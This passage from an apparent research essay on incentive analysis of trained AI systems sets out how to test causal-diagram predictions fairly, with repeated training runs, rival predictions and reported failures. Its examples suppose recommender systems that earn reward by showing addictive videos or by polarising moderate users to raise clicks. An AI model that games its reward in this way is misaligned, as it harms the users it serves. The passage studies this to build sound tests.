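Most of the evidence from trained systems can't contradict the theorems, which are about optimal policies. When a graph permits an incentive, it shows only that the incentive is possible, so a system that doesn't act on it is no counterexample. When a graph rules out an incentive, a system that behaves as if it had one may be far from optimal, or may be causing a side effect.

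There may also be several optimal policies. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommender gets a reward of 1 when a user watches the video it shows. Users watch any video that matches their taste or is addictive. Showing each user what they like and showing everyone addictive videos both earn 1, so the theory cannot predict which policy the system will learn. That depends on the training process.

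### What a fair test would look like

A fair test needs predictions that could turn out wrong. The analyst would draw the diagram and estimate its numbers before training begins, then state what the system will do and how many exceptions would count as a failure.

The recommender that shows political or apolitical posts would be a suitable test. If a fraction *p* of moderate users can be polarised, political posts earn 0.4 + 0.4*p* clicks each and apolitical posts earn 0.5. An optimal system rewarded for actual clicks should switch to political posts when *p* rises above one quarter. A system rewarded for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions should show apolitical posts whatever *p* is. An experimenter could train both systems in a simulator at many values of *p* and check whether only the first switches.

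She also needs a rival prediction. For example, if training credited posts only with clicks from users who were still moderate, both systems would show apolitical posts at every value of *p*. Alternatively, a system might keep whatever mix of posts it started with, regardless of *p*. Varying the starting mix as well would let her tell all three predictions apart.

The analyst would need to train many systems at each value of *p*, not just observe one trained system many times. The 30 runs in the block experiments show how consistently each finished model behaves, but not whether training it again would produce the same behaviour. Close to *p* = 0.25 the two kinds of post earn almost the same, so she should expect mixed results there and base her conclusion on values further away. She should also report runs in which training fails, because leaving them out could make trained systems look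 closer to optimal than they usually are.

Langlois and Everitt come closest to this design. They give proofs, run each algorithm 100 times and present evidence against a rival explanation. Repeating the experiment with language models would be harder, since training one many times is expensive and developers often combine several rewards. Experimenters could start with small models, which are cheaper to retrain. If the results contradicted the diagram, the experimenters could revise it, but they would then have to test the new version on fresh training runs.
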